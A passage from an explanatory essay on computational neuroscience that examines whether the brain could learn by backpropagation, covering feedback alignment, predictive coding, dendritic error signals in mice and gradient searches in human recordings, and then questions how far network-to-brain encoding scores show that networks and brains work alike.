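- Raising w₁ raises h at a rate of x = 1, so the gradient of w₁ is −2 × 1 = −2.

Each weight then moves against its gradient, by a tenth of the gradient's size. That takes w₁ to 0.7 and w₂ to 2.05. The new output is 0.7 × 2.05 = 1.435, and E falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. The change to w₁ is four times as large because w₁ has four times as much effect on the output. Adding 0.01 to w₁ would have raised the original output from 1 to 1.02, while adding 0.01 to w₂ would have raised it only to 1.005.

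Trials like these could replace backpropagation altogether, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion of them for every example. Backpropagation gets all the gradients from one backward sweep, at about twice the cost of producing the output, because each layer reuses what the sweep worked out for the layer after it. In a network with many units, the error δ of each unit is

δ = f′(a) × (v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + … + vₙδₙ)

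Here δ₁ to δₙ are the errors of the units that this unit feeds, and v₁ to vₙ are the weights on its connections to them. The factor f′(a) is the slope of the unit's function f at its current total input a. It measures how much the unit's output would change if that input rose slightly.

The change to w₁ therefore depends on w₂, a connection elsewhere in the network. If w₂ had been −2, the output would have been −1 and the gradient of w₁ would have been +6, so w₁ should have gone down. The activity on either side of w₁ would still have been 1 and 0.5, so that activity alone can't determine even the direction of the change.

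### The objections from biology

Francis Crick argued in 1989 that real neurons could not learn by backpropagation. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) sets out three main objections to the idea that the brain uses it.

A synapse has no access to the error. It changes according to local signals, such as the activity of the two cells it joins. In the chain, the synapse corresponding to w₁ has the values 1 and 0.5 available, but its update requires −2. On a computer, a separate part of the program calculates that number and applies it.

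Another problem is how the error gets back to earlier cells. Spikes normally travel one way along an axon, so the error would have to return through other fibres. To deliver −2 to the middle cell, those fibres would have to multiply the error by 2, the strength of the forward synapse. Once the first training step raised that strength to 2.05, they would have to multiply by 2.05 instead. Whittington and Bogacz note that pairs of cortical neurons connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) treats the need for matching strengths as the obstacle that remains after other proposals have at least partly dealt with the rest.

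The remaining difficulty is that a spike is all-or-none. A slightly larger input usually changes nothing, but at the threshold it adds a whole spike. The slope f′(a) is therefore zero almost everywhere and has no finite value at the threshold. Multiplying an error by a slope of zero gives zero, so no correction would get past the first layer of spiking cells it reached.

This looks like the weakest of the objections. A firing rate averaged over a tenth of a second can change smoothly even though single spikes cannot. Engineers also get good results training spiking networks with an invented smooth slope in the backward sweep, called a surrogate gradient. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, they usually train large spiking networks this way on ordinary chips and then move them to spiking hardware.

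Timing is also a problem, because a training program runs the network forwards and then sends the errors back, whereas cortical neurons send signals up and down the hierarchy at the same time. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) points out that activity from higher areas could then interfere with responses to sensory input, and sensory input could corrupt the information about errors.

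A brain could avoid most of these problems by broadcasting a single signal instead of sending errors back through the network. In a three-factor rule, each synapse keeps a fading trace of its recent activity, and a chemical such as dopamine, released after a success, strengthens the synapses that still carry a trace. But because every synapse gets the same signal, each one's contribution shows up only over many trials, as its random fluctuations coincide with good or bad results. The neuroscientist Mark Harnett said that this kind of learning "works, but it's inefficient" (*Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026).

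### Feedback through the wrong weights

The return path for errors can be much less precise than it is in backpropagation. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors back through fixed random weights, a method called feedback alignment, and their networks still learned.

The two-weight chain shows why it can work. Suppose the return path multiplies the error by −1 instead of 2, which is wrong in both size and sign. The first step lowers w₁ to 0.4, and the output drops from 1 to 0.82. The error grows for seven more steps, until the output is about −1.9. By then w₁ is negative, so the ordinary correction to w₂, which depends on the output of the middle unit, is lowering w₂ as well. At the twelfth step w₂ turns negative, so the forward weight has adapted to match the sign of the return path. Every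 correction now goes the right way, and after 15 steps the output is 1.98.

This adaptation stalls in deep networks. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trained convolutional networks of one to four layers on small photographs and found that accuracy under feedback alignment fell as they added layers. In the four-layer network, feedback alignment kept making similar corrections. A hundred successive corrections covered fewer than 20 independent directions, and only 12 by the end of training, compared with nearly a hundred under backpropagation.

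On ImageNet, a standard eight-layer network trained by feedback alignment classified 0.1% of images correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. Two training aids that spread the corrections over more directions raised this to 20.2%, compared with 56.6% for backpropagation with the same aids. One of the aids uses information about a whole layer of weights, so it is not a plausible model of a synapse.

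Feedback connections work much better when they learn. The Kolen–Pollack method changes a forward connection and its return connection by the same amount, which depends only on signals available at their two ends. Both connections also decay slightly at each step, so any initial difference between them fades. If the two start 3 apart and decay by 1% a step, they are 0.02 apart after 500 steps. Al Mubasher and Awad report that a 50-layer network misclassified 23.9% of ImageNet pictures when trained this way, 23.4% with a related method called Weight Mirror, and 22.9% with backpropagation. The need for mirrored weights no longer looks like a decisive argument, although these methods still assume that errors travel separately from the network's ordinary activity.

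### Errors as a form of activity

Predictive coding addresses the lack of a local error by representing errors in the network's activity. Each unit has a paired error unit, which carries the difference between the unit's activity and a prediction of it. The weights change only after the network has settled into the state that minimizes the sum of the squares of these differences.

In the chain, hold the output at the correct answer, 2, and let h vary. The prediction for h is w₁x = 0.5 and the prediction for the output is w₂h = 2h, so the network minimises

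½(h − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2h)²

The middle unit settles at h = 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.4 there and 0.2 at the output. Each weight changes in proportion to its input times the error at the unit it feeds into, which gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for w₁ and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for w₂. Both changes are in the right direction, but their ratio is about 2.2 to 1, whereas backpropagation gives 4 to 1. The ratio approaches 4 to 1 as the pull on the output towards 2 gets weaker.

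Each synapse now has the information needed to update its strength. However, the settling still uses w₂ in both directions, since the output error is multiplied by w₂ = 2 when it acts on h. Al Mubasher and Awad list predictive coding among the methods that relax the mirroring requirement, which seems right only if the return connections can learn to match the forward ones.

Predictive coding has recently scaled much better than its reputation suggested. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) showed it working in networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet pictures by weakly nudging its output. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of test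 images, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation. Their best version compares two settled states, one with the output nudged towards the correct answer and one with it nudged away, which would be awkward for a brain. A version that needs only one state, with the direction of the nudge chosen at random for each picture, was still competitive.

Some evidence suggests that brains have neurons that carry error signals. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) cites responses to mismatches between expected and actual events in humans, other primates, mice and birds, and argues that pyramidal cells in the cortex's second and third layers encode errors. However, a response to a surprise may simply direct attention rather than guide learning.

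Other models put the error in a separate part of the same cell. In a pyramidal neuron, signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, and those from higher areas mostly on the distant upper dendrites. The upper dendrites could therefore be the separate compartment for teaching signals that von Hünerbein and colleagues argue for. Greedy, Zhu and colleagues propose in *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) that feedback to the dendrites controls bursts of spikes, which change synapses. Their simulated circuits learned to recognise complex images.

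Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, showed that the exact gradient for a branching dendrite is a quantity available at the synapse multiplied by the error for that stretch of dendrite. With a rough, partly shared error signal, their networks scored five to six percentage points below backpropagation on three sets of small, simple images. With the exact error, even a simpler version of the rule came close to backpropagation. The main limit was therefore the quality of the feedback, so it matters what kind of feedback real dendrites get.

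### Opposite signals in mouse dendrites

Whether a teaching signal is right for a neuron depends on what that neuron contributes to the task, and nobody knows what a particular cortical neuron contributes to playing the piano. Francioni, Tang and colleagues solved this problem by assigning the contributions themselves. Their study, from Harnett's laboratory, appeared as a preprint in 2025, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, and *Nature* published it in February 2026.

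Researchers held six mice under a microscope that shows neural activity as changes in fluorescence. In each mouse they chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. A computer turned a striped pattern on a screen according to the average activity of the "plus" group minus that of the "minus" group. Activity in the plus group turned the pattern towards horizontal, and activity in the minus group turned it back towards vertical. If the pattern reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. The two groups were mixed together in the tissue and equally active at the start, so exciting the whole region would not have helped.

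The researchers set the target so that ordinary activity would reach it about half the time. The mice succeeded in 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The plus neurons stayed about as active as before, while the minus neurons became less active.

The researchers recorded each neuron's activity near its cell body and far up its main dendrite. Both places were nearly always active together, so the researchers compared the sizes of the two responses. For each neuron, they found the line that best predicted the dendrite's response from the cell body's, and measured how far above or below it each event fell. In events above the line, the dendrite was more active than expected from the cell body's activity.

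When the pattern was turning towards the target, the dendrites of the plus neurons were relatively more active than those of the minus neurons, and when it was turning away, the difference reversed. A single broadcast signal would have shifted this measure in the same direction in both groups. The reversal appeared in all six mice, and it also held for neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. The difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and was visible only in averages over hundreds of measurements.

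In a second set of mice, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory cells at the surface of the cortex, which suppress the upper dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn. Their success rate was 51% in the early sessions and 56% in the later ones, neither reliably above chance.

This is good evidence that learning the task depends on the upper dendrites, but the light affected more than the teaching signal. In the preprint's recordings, it also reduced the rate of activity at the cell bodies by about four-fifths. The team recalibrated the task with the light on so that the target stayed achievable, but cortex with so little activity might fail to learn for other reasons.

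The signals may also depend less strictly on a neuron's causal role than they first appear to. Neighbouring neurons that had no effect on the pattern, but tended to fire with one of the groups, had the same dendritic signals as that group. Francioni and colleagues do not know whether the signals come from higher cortical areas, neuromodulators or local circuits. They also do not know whether the signals change synapses or instead help with the task from moment to moment. The evidence comes from a handful of controlling cells per mouse, in one brain region.

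Another mouse study, *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* (2026), found that activity in the upper dendrites was closely timed to a cue to respond, while the timing of activity in the cell bodies varied more. This supports the idea that the two parts of a neuron carry different information, but it doesn't show that the upper dendrites signal errors.

### Searching for gradients in human brains

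If the brain used something close to backpropagation, the errors would have to travel as neural activity, and recordings might detect them. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for these errors using eight deep networks that process images. Some had learned from labelled pictures, some from captioned pictures and some from pictures alone.

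The researchers used two existing sets of recordings. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 scenes during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen and locates brain activity precisely but is slow. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 pictures during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and times activity precisely. For each picture, the researchers calculated the networks' forward activity and the gradients that backpropagation would use to correct the networks. They then fitted weighted sums of these numbers to the brain data and tested the fit on pictures they left out. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and measured brain activity.

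They made three predictions about a brain that used backpropagation:

- The gradients should predict brain activity.
- They should match it later than the forward activity does, because the error is available only once there is an answer.
- They should match the higher visual areas first and the lower ones afterwards, with each network layer's gradients matching the same areas as its forward activity.

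The first prediction held for all eight networks. Gradients even improved on predictions from forward activity alone, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared.

The other two failed. In the detailed analysis of DINOv3, a network trained without labels, forward activity matched the brain in layer order, with early layers first. For gradients, the match peaked at the same time in all layers, when the match for the last layer's forward activity also peaked. The spatial arrangement was also wrong. For forward activity, areas further from V1 tended to match later layers (a correlation of 0.35). For gradients, the relation was weakly reversed (−0.27), and early visual areas best matched the gradients of late layers.

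The successful prediction is weaker evidence for backpropagation than it sounds. A gradient depends on both the picture and the error, so it can predict a brain's response to the picture even if the brain computes no gradients. Comparing the gradients with forward activity accounts only for what a weighted sum of that activity can express. If the gradients contain more complicated combinations of the same visual information, and the visual cortex computes similar combinations, the gradients would still add predictive power.

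These failures are limited evidence against backpropagation in the brain. The participants watched pictures or reported whether they had seen them before, and nobody was teaching them a new visual skill, so there may have been few learning signals to find. The gradients also came from the networks' training goals, and a brain using backpropagation for some other goal would produce different ones. As Raugel and colleagues acknowledge, neither recording method can separate the layers of the cortex or detect learning at individual synapses.

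### Neuron-specific signals without proof of backpropagation

The signals found in the mice would be almost invisible in recordings like those in the human study. Plus and minus neurons lay side by side, and their dendrites carried opposite signals, which would largely cancel out in an fMRI measurement because it combines hundreds of thousands of neurons. The human study is therefore evidence against large-scale gradients passing down the visual areas after each picture, but not against error signals in the dendrites of individual cells.

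The mouse study counts against the idea that this kind of learning relies on a broadcast signal alone. In the two-weight chain, each chosen neuron is the middle unit, and the computer's rule for turning the pattern is w₂, positive for one group and negative for the other. The dendrites carried a signal that depended on the sign of w₂, which is the information needed to adjust the synapses onto the middle unit. A ready-made mirror connection could not have supplied this information, because the signs were random and the path from neuron to pattern ran through a computer. The brain presumably learned the signs from how the pattern moved when the neurons fired.

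Deep networks trained with backpropagation also give each unit its own signal, but so do those trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding or target propagation, so this similarity does not single out backpropagation. Target propagation sends each unit a desired level of activity instead of an error. Francioni and colleagues consider it another possible explanation of their results. The dendritic signals fit textbook backpropagation badly in one respect, because they followed the change in the error rather than its size. If the pattern stays the same distance from the target, backpropagation keeps producing a correction, whereas a signal that follows change drops to zero.

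The experiment also did not test the hardest part of credit assignment, because the chosen neurons controlled the pattern directly. Backpropagation matters most for cells that affect the result through several further layers of cells. A stronger test would have neurons in one cortical area control the pattern and record from dendrites in a lower area that sends signals to it. If the brain uses backpropagation, the signals in the lower area should match the errors in the higher one, weighted by the connections between them. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether errors pass between levels in this way or whether each level computes its own.

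## Whether network activity predicts brain activity

The search for gradients in human brains built on older, more successful work comparing network activity with brain activity. When a deep network and a person process the same photograph, the network's forward activity predicts part of the activity in the person's visual cortex. Language models likewise predict activity in the brain areas that respond to language. The method behind these results can give a high score to a network that differs from the brain in important ways, although people often cite the results as evidence that networks and brains work alike.

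### How an encoding model works

To build an encoding model, researchers show a person in a scanner a few thousand pictures and record the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. They run the same pictures through a trained network and record the outputs of its units, usually one layer at a time. For each voxel, they use most of the pictures to find a weighted sum of the units' outputs that comes close to the voxel's response. They then predict the responses to the remaining pictures and correlate the predictions with the measurements to get the encoding score. The procedure also works with sentences in place of pictures, or with electrodes in a monkey's brain in place of voxels.

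The usual way to fit the sums is ridge regression, which finds the table of weights W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X has a row for each picture and a column for each unit, while Y has a row for each picture and a column for each voxel. The first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how heavily large weights count against a solution. (These weights belong to the encoding model. The network's own weights stay as training left them.)

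Suppose one unit outputs 1 and 2 for two pictures, and a voxel's responses are 2 and 4. The best weight is 10/(5 + λ), which is 2 when λ is zero and 1 when λ is 5. The penalty worsens the fit to these two pictures, but it helps when there are many units. With 1,000 units and 500 pictures, some set of weights will usually reproduce any 500 responses exactly, even random ones, but those weights would then be useless for predicting the response to the next picture. This is also why the score is based only on pictures left out of the fitting.

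Even a perfect model would not score 1, because the measured response to a picture varies from one showing to the next. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by showing each picture several times. Suppose the average response over half of the showings correlates at 0.5 with the average over the other half. Averaging all the showings cancels more of the noise, so the full average is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability as 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. The pictures therefore account for 67% of the variation in the full average, and a perfect model would correlate with it at √0.67, or 0.82.

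A network that scores 0.49 has reached 60% of the ceiling or, equivalently, explained 0.49²/0.67 = 36% of the explainable variance. Papers use both scales, so percentages from different papers often can't be compared directly.

### The case for similarity

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) made this kind of comparison influential with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They compared many convolutional networks and found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys. The best network explained nearly half of the explainable variance in those responses, although it had not been trained on brain data. Its last layer best matched the inferior temporal cortex, and a middle layer best matched V4, an earlier area. Training a network on a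 task that the brain also performs seemed to push it towards a solution similar to the brain's.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result for language in *The neural architecture of language*. They tested 43 language models against recordings of brain activity in people who read or listened to text. The best models came close to the noise ceiling in some recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match brain activity better.

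The networks in such comparisons usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what produces a good match. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) varies one factor at a time. It compares eight versions of DINOv3, the network later used in the study of gradients, with the same fMRI and MEG recordings.

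Training had the largest effect. The average score across voxels was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The average is low partly because it includes voxels that the network hardly predicts and is not corrected for noise. The score reached half its final value about 2% of the way through training. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with areas at the front of the brain developed last.

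Size mattered much less. A version with 21 million weights scored 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107, so about fifty times as many weights raised the score by about 11%, mostly in the higher areas. Some of this gain may come from the method, because larger networks usually have more units in each layer for the encoding model to combine. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's size did not reliably predict how well it matched the brain once they controlled for the number of units.

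Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of identical design on 10 million images each to isolate the effect of image type. One was trained on ordinary photographs, another on satellite pictures and the third on microscope images of cells. The type of image affected how closely the networks matched the brain, and the most brain-like networks overall were large ones trained on the largest number of ordinary photographs.

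A network's design seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke the activity of many networks into more than 200,000 dimensions. Each dimension is a weighted combination of a layer's units, chosen so that dimensions from the same layer are uncorrelated. Some of the networks differed only in their random starting weights, others in their design and others in the task they were trained on. For each dimension, the researchers measured how well other networks' activity could predict it and how well eight people's fMRI responses could.

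Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures, so they were specific to one network and absent from the brain recordings. A small group scored high on both. The two measures correlated at 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets of trained networks, and at 0.29 to 0.40 after Chen and Bonner adjusted for how much of a network's activity each dimension carries. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

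This agreement is good evidence that the similarity is real, since networks with very different designs are unlikely to match one another and the brain by chance. It also makes the similarity less informative about how the brain works. If a convolutional network and a transformer both arrive at the dimensions that match the brain, we can't tell from the match which of them, if either, processes images as the brain does.

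### Predicting the network from the brain

Chen and Bonner predicted network activity from brain activity, the reverse of the usual procedure. The direction makes a large difference, as a model with three units shows. Unit a responds to animals, unit b responds to outdoor scenes, and unit c responds when an object is in its usual setting:

| Picture | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
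| Zebra in a kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chair on grass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chair in a kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the brain has only two signals, identical to a and b. An encoding model predicts both perfectly by giving c a weight of zero. Predicting the network's units from the brain's signals works for a and b but not for c. The average of c is 0.5 for both animals and chairs, and 0.5 both outdoors and indoors, so neither signal helps predict it, and the best weighted sum is 0.5 for every picture. The network could have a thousand more units with no counterpart in the brain and still get a perfect score on the usual test, which only measures how well the network predicts the brain.

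In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, Muzellec and Kar applied the reverse test to recordings they made from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The animals saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, against various backgrounds (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other stylised forms.

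Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units whose activity could not be predicted from the neurons. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. They also found that the network units that could be predicted from neurons were more closely related to behaviour than the others. This matters because a network might contain units that make no difference to its answers. Kar concludes that a model whose units cannot be predicted from neurons is a poor hypothesis about the brain, and that current networks solve visual tasks partly by strategies the brain may not use.

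The comparison between monkeys is an important control, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Electrodes sample about the same number of cells in each monkey, which by itself would tend to make prediction similar in both directions. A network can supply thousands of units as predictors, while electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the inferior temporal cortex, so a property might be present in cells that nobody recorded. Chen and Bonner's result makes this less likely to be the full explanation, because their fMRI data covered the entire visual cortex and still couldn't predict most network dimensions. Blurred measurements can't fully explain that result either, because other networks predicted those dimensions no better, even though the researchers could read those networks' activity exactly.

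A weighted sum can also miss information that is present. In the table, c is 1 exactly when a and b agree, so a brain with a and b could compute c, although no weighted sum of them gives it. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, found that even networks of the same design can look different for a related reason. They trained copies of one network that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Weighted sums of the outputs of units in one copy predicted the outputs of units in another only moderately well. The totals inside the units, before the function f turned them into outputs, were much more alike. The team got better predictions by undoing f, fitting weighted sums and then applying f again.

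Thobani and colleagues propose comparing a model with a brain using the strictest kind of mapping that still works well between two brains. Too strict a mapping makes the brains of two healthy mice look unrelated, while too flexible a mapping can make two different brain areas look the same. They also insist on testing the mapping in both directions, since activity in any brain in a population should predict activity in any other. By this standard, the extra units in current networks still count against those networks, although a test that allows for f might find fewer extra units.

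### Face areas and face units

Some patches of the human visual cortex respond most to faces, others to bodies and others to places. Trained networks develop units that respond most to the same categories, so networks and brains seem to arrive at the same solution independently. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) tested how similar these units and patches are.

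A voxel is usually called face-selective if it responds more to faces than to anything else. This includes voxels that respond only to faces and voxels that respond strongly to almost everything but slightly more to faces. The researchers used standard test images to look for face, body and place units, and found them in 36 trained networks but in none of 20 untrained ones. They then compared how these units and the corresponding brain areas responded to 515 natural scenes.

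People's brains were almost identical by this measure. After correction for noise, the average response of one person's face area typically correlated at 0.98 with that of another person's face area, and the figures for the body and place areas were 0.99 and 1.01. (The correction can push a correlation slightly above 1.) The best network fell short of the human level by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for places. Some of the brain's other specialised areas resembled its face area more than the typical network's face units did.

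Averages can hide similarities in the detailed pattern of activity, so the researchers also compared which pairs of pictures produced similar patterns and which produced different ones. The gaps for the best network grew to 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75.

Networks nevertheless predict the brain's face area fairly well when an encoding model can use all their units. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that the prediction held up without the face units, and that the face units alone were not enough. The information that distinguishes one scene from another in the face area is spread through the network rather than concentrated in its face units. The network and the brain therefore share some information, but hold it in parts that do not correspond. In Marr's terms, this is weaker than a match of mechanism, and it leaves open whether later stages use the information in the same way.

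### One best representation, or many?

Theorists disagree about why networks and brains match. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, capable systems converge because they all model the same reality. With enough data and capacity, an image network, a language model and a brain should arrive at much the same representation, and any remaining differences would be errors or noise.

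Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this conclusion is premature. An animal's "Umwelt", a term from biology, is the part of the world that matters to it and that it can sense and act on. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light, which reveals patterns on flowers, but not red. A bee with a larger brain would not develop human vision, because humans have different needs. On this account, two systems share representations to the extent that they share senses, goals, surroundings and limits on energy. Differences between them can be useful adaptations. For example, the human eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view, and Bosch and colleagues note that sharp vision everywhere would require a brain about ten times as large.

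The two hypotheses make different predictions about the effect of changing the training data. If networks converge on the same representation whatever their training data, as the Platonic account holds, one trained on satellite pictures should eventually match a human brain as well as one trained on ordinary photographs. The advantage of ordinary photographs in the DINOv3 comparison favours the Umwelt account, but the experiment used only 10 million images of each type, so it can't show whether more satellite pictures would have closed the gap. The Platonic account does predict the steady improvement with size and training.

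Evidence from the face areas is also mixed. Human brains closely resembled one another there, while the networks differed from the brain and from one another. Because their mismatches varied, the networks look more like imperfect approximations of a common target. A mismatch in the same direction across all networks would have suggested that their needs differ from the brain's. Yet some mismatches were consistent enough for people to describe, which is hard to explain as pure noise.

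The universal dimensions don't settle the matter either. Most of those networks learned from ImageNet or a smaller version of it, so they shared much of their Umwelt. The Umwelt hypothesis allows all systems to share some representations if they face the same demands, which makes it hard to refute. It would be easier to test if its supporters could predict which differences in training should produce which differences in representation.

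### Language areas and the rest of thought

Language models raise a different problem, because they may predict activity in a brain area without representing what that area responds to. Models trained only on text predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, even though text contains no sounds. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) explains that longer written words usually contain more speech sounds, so the models' information about the number of letters helps predict how the auditory cortex responds to those sounds. When her team disrupted the models' information about word length, the models no longer predicted this activity.

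Her team recognised the problem only because neuroscientists already understood the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar part of the brain, they could easily have mistaken the score for a discovery. Toneva therefore suggests treating a language model somewhat like a laboratory mouse, which scientists can study, alter and compare even though nobody designed it as a theory of the human body. Researchers can use an encoding score to find something worth investigating, then disrupt part of the model to test what produced the score.

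The near-perfect scores of 2021 have a related weakness, which *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) traced to how earlier studies divided their sentences between fitting and testing. Brain signals drift slowly, so two sentences read one after the other get somewhat similar responses whatever they mean. If one is used for fitting and the other for testing, the encoding model can use the drift to predict the response. When the sentences were divided at random, a simple predictor based only on how close together in time they were read did better than the language models. Keeping whole passages together avoids most of the problem and lowers the scores.

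Even a valid match between a network and the brain's language areas would cover only part of what people do with language. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence, the knowledge of a language's words and grammar, from functional competence, the use of language to reason, describe the world and deal with other people. The brain processes the two differently. A group of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds to speech, writing and sign language, but little or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles or music. Some people lose most of their language after a stroke but can still do sums and play chess.

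Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models had largely mastered formal competence, but that their functional competence remained patchy. The second judgement is already dated, because leading models now do well in mathematics and programming. But it is still true that the brain does most of its reasoning outside the language areas. So a model that predicts activity in those areas well may resemble them in how it handles grammar and word meaning, but this is no evidence that it reasons as people do.

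AlKhamissi and colleagues found the same division when they followed language models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training. The models' match with the brain's language areas rose with their formal competence. It was less closely related to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. Once models predicted the next word better than people do, further gains no longer came with a better match. A more capable language model is therefore not necessarily a better model of the language areas. To test whether it reasons like a person, researchers would have to compare it with the brain areas people use for reasoning.

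### A model that predicts choices

Psychologists have had much the same dispute about behaviour. Binz and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, an openly released language model, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and other standard subjects.

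Given a description of an experiment and a new participant's choices so far, Centaur predicted the next choice better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It could also predict choices when a familiar task was given a new story, such as when participants chose between magic carpets instead of spaceships to reach treasure.

Centaur's critics accept most of these figures but dispute what they show. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that Centaur could repeat lists of digits far longer than the seven or so most people can hold in mind. A psychological theory of memory should explain that limit, and a model without the limit can't, however well it predicts choices in other tasks.

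Another objection is that Centaur may rely on patterns in the participant's earlier choices, which are part of its input. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a program that copies the last choice will be right 80% of the time without any information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions or replaced them with misleading ones. On some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did, which suggests that it relied partly on such patterns. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices by itself, and these differed systematically from human ones.

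This is similar to the language models' word-length problem, since a prediction can succeed through any pattern that goes along with the real cause. But Binz and colleagues also gave an example of how prediction can help with explanation, by showing where a theory could be improved. They looked for choices in one experiment that Centaur predicted and an existing simple theory did not. Such choices are probably regular enough to explain, whereas those that nobody can predict may be noise. By studying them, the researchers arrived at a revised theory that explained the choices in a way people can understand and fitted the data about as well as Centaur.

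### Does prediction explain?

Some laboratories now train large models directly on brain recordings instead of using an image or language network. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink, among others, released or began building such models in 2026, and several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on this approach. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body too.

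Optimism about models that predict brain activity is reasonable. Recordings from different groups of neurons, and from different animals, often reveal the same overall patterns of activity. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that a large model can learn these shared patterns from data pooled across many individuals and tasks, and that neuroscientists can then study the patterns. Researchers can also use such a model for experiments that would be impractical in an animal, such as testing a million pictures to find the one predicted to excite a particular cell most. They can then show the animal that picture to check the prediction.

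Ellie Pavlick, a Brown University computer scientist who has written on the question with the neuroscientist Thomas Serre, objects that "You can't explain one black box with another black box" (The Brown Daily Herald, *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience*, 2026). The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* warns of "prediction without compression", meaning accurate predictions without the simpler general principles scientists look for.

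A model that predicts brain activity well may be hard to understand, and it may also work differently from the brain. Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested this in 2020 with artificial data from a system whose workings they knew. Nautilus reports that some of the models that best predicted the data were the least like the system that produced it. Researchers can't run this check on real brains, because they don't know in advance how the activity is produced. Thobani and colleagues are more hopeful. Their mapping between brains predicted activity accurately and also distinguished different brain areas, so accurate prediction need not conflict with identifying mechanisms.

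Much of the disagreement is about which predictions count. A model that has matched brain activity on ordinary photographs may fail when researchers change something that normally stays the same, such as by silencing part of a monkey's brain, as Kar and DiCarlo did in their study of recurrent loops. If a model predicts which pictures the monkey will then fail to recognise, it has captured something about causes, and a model that has learned only which signals occur together will usually get this wrong. Few encoding studies have included such a test.

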